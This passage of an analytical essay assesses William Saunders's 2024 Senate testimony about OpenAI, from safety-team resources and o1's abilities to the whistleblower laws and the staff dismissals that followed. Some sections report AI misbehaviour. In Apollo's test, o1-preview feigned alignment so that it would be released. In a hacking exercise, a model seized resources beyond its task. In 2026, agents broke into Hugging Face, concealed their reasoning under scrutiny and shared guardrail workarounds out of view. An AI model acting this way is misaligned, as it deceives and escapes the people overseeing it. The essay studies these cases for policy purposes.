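Saunders told the Senate that the leaders of the Superalignment team, and many of its key researchers, resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He had seen part of the struggle himself, and Jan Leike had been his manager for much of his time at OpenAI. But the leaders resigned three months after he did, so his account of their departure is partly inference.

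When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Ilya Sutskever's influence. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

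According to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, the team got only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI broke up the team, which then had about 25 people, after less than a year, so the team could not receive any compute planned for later years. Until then, OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, in which case 1–2% was much too low, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, in which case the company was on schedule.

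OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike's public criticism by writing that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. This is a real disagreement about research, and people who hold their view might in good faith give a theory team less compute, but it does not explain why the company announced the 20% commitment.

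The reporting supports Saunders's claim about resources better than almost any of his others. He was also right that many researchers left. Fortune names eight who left after Leike and Sutskever, including Jeff Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked with Saunders on explaining neurons. But the shortage of resources may not have been the only reason for the departures. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities.

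### The gold medal

In high school Saunders spent years training for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. He told the senators that OpenAI's new system, which he called GPT-o1, "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal". He had left OpenAI seven months earlier and was relying on the company's published results, which he misstated.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company gave o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 olympiad under the same conditions as the human contestants. The model had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 answers to each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile and four points short of a bronze medal. According to *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), the medal cutoffs that year were 217 for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold.

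OpenAI then relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, two hundred times the contest limit, and the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system could write gold-medal answers but could not reliably pick them out from thousands of worse ones, which it would have needed to do to win gold under the contest's limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI's method for choosing 50 answers did help, since 50 random picks would have scored only 156 on average.

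Saunders was about a year early. In 2025 OpenAI reached gold level with 50 submissions and the same time limit as human contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score at the International Olympiad in Informatics 2025*). This time it used general-purpose models, with none trained specially for the contest. By September 2026 researchers were publishing methods for reaching that level. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes one that reaches gold on the 2025 problems, also with 50 submissions. Saunders's error exaggerated what o1 could do, but it would have been a bigger mistake to dismiss his wider point about rapid progress because of it.

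### Biological weapons

Saunders was much more accurate about biology. He said o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had written almost exactly the same thing in the system card, where it rated the model Medium for this risk.

He left out the limits that OpenAI put on this finding. OpenAI wrote that the added risk was small because the experts already knew a great deal. It also wrote that the models did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The second limit is open to some doubt, because OpenAI's tests included long written questions about laboratory work, and a model's answers to those don't show how well it could coach a beginner in a laboratory.

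Saunders also said that every AI system of the time was vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to give help it should refuse. The system card supports this claim. When outside testers used automated jailbreaks, o1-preview resisted them 44% of the time and o1-mini, a smaller version, 15%.

OpenAI had called o1's ability a possible early sign of what was coming, and its risk ratings for later models did rise. In January 2025 OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated the model Medium for chemical, biological and nuclear risk, as o1-preview had been, and Medium for autonomy, where o1-preview had been Low. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5's reasoning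 model the same way a month later. Saunders had told the Senate less than a year before these two releases that OpenAI was not ready for models with a High rating.

### The two three-year forecasts

Saunders made two forecasts that are easy to confuse. In his prepared statement, he said it was "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, but he gave no probability. Later, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people, Saunders instead gave "at least a 10% chance" that something "catastrophically dangerous" would exist in about three years. He added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years.

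Both forecasts run to about September 2027, counting from the hearing. The forecast about danger is more useful because it gives a probability, but it is very hard to prove wrong. If the chance was 10%, no such system would exist by the deadline nine times out of ten. The forecast is also about what a system could do, so it could come true without any catastrophe happening.

Saunders's timeline for AGI was among the shorter ones, but others held similar views. Toner testified that many people inside the top companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be only one to three years away. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

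Saunders's forecast about danger looks much less far-fetched now. In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview Low for hacking. In July 2026 its models hacked into another company on their own. Experts told Fortune that those models may have reached the category at which OpenAI was supposed to pause development under its own policy. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, which OpenAI defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. But Saunders had named autonomous cyberattacks as one of the two main dangers, and his forecast was about what systems would be able to do.

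Saunders's claims about AGI are harder to assess. He told the senators that AGI meant systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most human jobs. The AI agents of 2026 fit the first part of that description fairly well, but they can't yet do most human jobs.

### Rewarding what looks right

"No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled," Saunders told the senators. His reason was how models are trained. A supervisor rewards a model when its work appears to be right, and training makes the model more likely to do similar things again. If the supervisor can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both earn the same reward, and a model may learn to be convincing because that is easier than being right.

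In Saunders's own 2022 experiment, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws even with a model's help. Supervisors who missed such flaws would reward the flawed answers. Saunders expected worse problems with more capable systems, which might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release.

The o1 system card already contained a small sign of this. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, strongly nudged o1-preview towards a goal and then showed it evidence that its developers wanted something else. In one version of the test, the evidence indicated that the developers would release the model only if it complied. The model sometimes pretended to share their aims so that it could pursue its own goal after release. Apollo had designed the test to elicit this behaviour, and the pretence was visible in the model's written reasoning. Apollo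 did not think the model could scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI found something similar in a hacking exercise. A bug had stopped the target computer from starting, so the task should have been impossible. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed out the answer. OpenAI called this benign but saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. The models that broke into Hugging Face less than two years later were also trying to get the answers.

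OpenAI had a reply to Saunders on control. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their thinking before they answer, and OpenAI suggested in its o1 announcement that people could monitor this text for signs of manipulation. The company wrote that this would work if the reasoning was legible and faithfully reflected what the model was doing.

That condition is now in doubt. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of scrutiny, according to a letter from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026). Blumenthal also wrote that researchers had found agents identifying themselves as OpenAI on an abandoned German website, where they had communicated with each other for weeks, shared ways around their guardrails and used anonymity tools to hide their activity.

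## What the four witnesses asked Congress to do, and what followed

Saunders made his claims about OpenAI in support of new laws, and the senators already had an outline for one. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, led it with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). In a press release that Public (2024) distributed, they said the hearing would explore ways to protect consumers and draw on the witnesses' first-hand experience. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Hawley said executives at the earlier hearings had made rosy predictions, always with a large financial interest in them, and that this panel could start to test those promises.

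The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, as published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit companies seeking a licence, and people harmed by AI could sue. Developers would have to disclose a model's limitations and information about its training data, and label deepfakes as AI-made. The framework also called for export controls and limits on AI products aimed at children.

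The senators' framework did not mention whistleblowers, and it required testing before release without saying that outsiders had to do it. Saunders asked for more on both points. The framework was also still an outline. When the senators announced it in September 2023, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, he told the witnesses that the text would be ready very shortly.

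### What Toner, Mitchell and Harris proposed

Helen Toner had helped to found a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University and had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony*, listed six measures that she thought would be useful whether or not powerful AI arrived soon:

1. Developers of high-stakes systems should have to report on their training data, their tests, their internal use of models and any real-world incidents.
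2. The government should pay for research on measuring what AI can do and making it safe.
3. Independent auditors should check some systems, perhaps under a federal authority that licenses the auditors.
4. Employees should have legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.
5. Government should hire more technical experts, and hire them faster.
6. Congress should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

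Toner considered auditors important because a company can show confidential information to a vetted outsider without publishing it. Senator John Kennedy asked why ordinary liability law wasn't enough. Toner replied that it was unclear how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell a system. She said the closest precedent was software security, which the courts had not handled especially well.

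Margaret Mitchell, who had started Google's Ethical AI team and was now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, testified in a personal capacity. In 2015 she had shown an AI system photographs of an explosion that wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, compared developers to cooks without recipes, arguing that they still had no mature science of how training data affects a model's behaviour.

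Mitchell wanted Congress to fund that research and to require companies to document their work, from choosing data to release and afterwards. Before building a large system, a company would have to show that it had studied the foreseeable harms. She preferred rules about what companies must demonstrate, such as equal performance for men and women, rather than rules about how they build systems. She also thought documentation would change behaviour, because developers who have to list the ways people might use a system must first think about them.

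David Evan Harris worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. He mainly argued that voluntary promises fail because they leave room for less careful competitors. For example, Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, and TikTok took the audience. Hendrix records him telling the senators that industry lobbyists in California tried to replace each "shall" in a bill with "may", which makes a duty optional. He wanted companies to need a licence, as doctors do, and to lose it if they broke the profession's code. He also wanted them to be liable for their products and to mark AI-made content with signals that are hard to remove, such as a pattern hidden in an image's pixels instead of a visible label that can be cropped out.

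### What Saunders asked for

Saunders first asked that employees have "a clear point of contact" in government and legal protection. He told Blumenthal that employees don't know which part of government understands a particular risk, or which part could act on it. He also wanted the protection to cover suspected harm or risk to society, not just suspected lawbreaking.

He also wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after release, with shared results. Testing after release makes sense because a model's abilities can change. Toner, for example, told the senators that companies were already turning chatbots into agents by adding a little extra software. Saunders did not say who should choose the testers, how long they should get or who should see the results, so a company could satisfy his request as worded by picking its own tester and allowing a week.

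Under the last part of the design, further requirements would apply only once tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability. A company whose model could not help anyone build a weapon would bear little more than the cost of testing. If the model could help, the company would have to follow rules it had known about in advance, such as rules on protecting the model from theft. Companies had begun to adopt voluntary policies of this kind, but no law enforced them. Saunders feared that without such rules, the decision would come after billions of dollars had been spent, with the safety questions still open.

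This would spare most models from most regulation, but the requirements would never apply if the tests missed a capability. Saunders had just told the senators that OpenAI might miss one.

### A rushed but lawful test

Suppose an employee helps test models for biological risk, and her company has promised customers a new model by a certain date. Her team has a week to test it. They finish the planned tests, but in one of them the model gave surprisingly good advice on a difficult laboratory step. She asks for two more weeks to investigate, and her managers refuse.

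In September 2024 she would have had very little legal protection. No law required a longer test, so she had no violation to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only for government employees. Protections for private-sector workers generally depend on particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

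An employee might argue that her company had misled its investors about safety, which would bring in the Securities and Exchange Commission. Toner said nobody in that position wants to stake a career on such a guess. She added that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If the law had set a minimum standard for testing, the employee could have reported a breach of it.

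Mitchell doubted that even good protections would work. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company can retaliate and claim another motive. She said that, as far as she could understand them, existing protections were "virtually meaningless".

### Where the witnesses disagreed

The four agreed on much of the policy, but not on what they were trying to prevent. Toner and Saunders thought companies might build AGI within years, and they wanted the government to prepare. Mitchell thought that trying to build AGI might be a mistake. In her view, calling a system "general-purpose" just means that nobody has specified its tasks. She wanted developers to build models for particular jobs instead, because testers could examine those much more thoroughly.

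She also argued that the same research would help with both present and existential harms, since a model is most likely to do something dangerous when its training data contains something similar. This is plausible for abusive images but less convincing for the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in 2026, because they used a previously unknown software flaw. Different training data might have made them worse at hacking, but no one could have removed an example of that flaw from the data.

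Harris, a sociologist by training, had attended conferences full of computer scientists who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He was undecided about the danger but found almost no disagreement on policy, because they also wanted licensing, registration, liability and labels. He is largely right about the first three. Labels mostly address deception and would do nothing about a stolen model, and a test for biological risk would not protect a schoolchild from a fake sexual image.

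Harris and Mitchell also differed over models whose weights anyone can download. Harris wanted no exemptions for them, because a company can never take such a model back. He complained that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted versions of an image generator trained on data that included child sexual abuse material. Mitchell said she had not known this and called it a serious concern. But she saw a range of options between open and closed. For example, a host could require people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading a model.

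### Innovation and China

Blumenthal asked all four about the usual objection that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Toner replied that some rules encourage invention. She said banks developed better card security when they had to pay for credit card fraud. Mitchell gave the example of privacy, where a clear goal had led researchers to methods with mathematical guarantees. Harris pointed out that the companies' chief executives kept calling for regulation while their lobbyists fought the bills.

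Toner said that China was already regulating its AI industry quite heavily while struggling with a weak economy and limited access to advanced chips. She thought it was far from overtaking the United States. Saunders worried more that a foreign government might steal a powerful model before anyone understood its dangers, leaving both countries with the model and each afraid of how the other would use it. He added that a large AI disaster would hurt innovation more than rules would, as Chernobyl had hurt nuclear power.

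These answers are good responses to the claim that all regulation is harmful, but they don't show that these particular measures would have no drawbacks. Toner told the senators that hers would "in no way impede further innovation", which is too strong, since audits and reports take time. Saunders's design would sometimes delay a release, as he intended.

### California's veto and the state laws that followed

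Saunders had already argued for a state law in August 2024, when he and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. The two men replied that OpenAI's opposition did not surprise them and that California could not wait for Congress.

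SB 1047 would have given Saunders much of what he wanted. It protected employees who warned the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law, and it required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, twelve days after the Senate hearing. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

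California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill than the SB 1047 he had vetoed a year earlier, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must give staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Employees who work on safety risks can also go to the state attorney general, though that office may not have the technical expertise Saunders wanted in a government contact point.

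According to Sayidali and colleagues, a warning about danger is protected only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The employee with the odd biological result might well qualify. A colleague who thought the model could break into one company's servers and do $50 million of damage would not, unless the developer had also broken the law. SB 53 has made that exception more useful, because a rushed test that falls short of the company's published framework may now be illegal. The law does not require outside testing.

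New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This addresses Saunders's call for transparency but not his call for independent testing. Illinois's SB 315 comes closer because it will require independent audits of large developers, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without running any new tests on a model.

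### The federal bills

Congress has not passed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, writes that it would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing before release and penalize those that refuse. The tests would cover weapons risks and loss of control. The bill would meet the first half of Saunders's request for testing, but it has not become law either.

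The closest match to Saunders's request for whistleblower protection is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. It would protect private-sector AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The employee in the example could report a danger without first estimating how many people might die. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

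In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but find three gaps. The bills would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for imposing one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is void may obey it anyway. The SEC treats imposing such an agreement as an offence in itself, and one of its 2024 cases ended in an $18 million penalty. The bills also leave out unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. And they don't explicitly define taking back an employee's equity as retaliation, although OpenAI threatened to do this in its exit agreement. One of the three authors,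 Karl Koch, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he has a stake in stronger laws, but the omissions he points to are specific and easy to fix.

### The White House pledge and the dismissals at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". One was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Saunders had asked for outside scrutiny, among other things, but he had argued against leaving it voluntary because he did not trust the companies to make these decisions by themselves.

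Two days after the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

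The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He says he was told that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter states that the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them.
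- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by human monitors. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked for its removal, that the IT department failed to act, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

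All three deny leaking to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang's case fits that explanation least well, because by her own account it began with an email, not with outside testers. It doesn't fit OpenAI's account well either, since dismissal seems a harsh response to an accident she reported herself. Without the policies or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a clear rule.

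Whistleblower law might not have helped them even if their account is accurate. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. Korbak also says that talking to METR was his job, which would mean he was not whistleblowing. Grassley's bill has much the same problem, because it mainly covers reports of danger, not routine work with an evaluator. The Right to Warn letter had asked companies to let staff raise concerns with a suitable independent organisation. METR, where Saunders later worked, fits that description fairly well.

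In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. This criticism is a little unfair, because a company can cooperate with an auditor and still have rules about what each employee may send. But staff need to know those rules, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write them down. They also asked it to honour Sam Altman's 12 September statement of support for giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Evaluators with that access would still depend on employees to tell them where to look.
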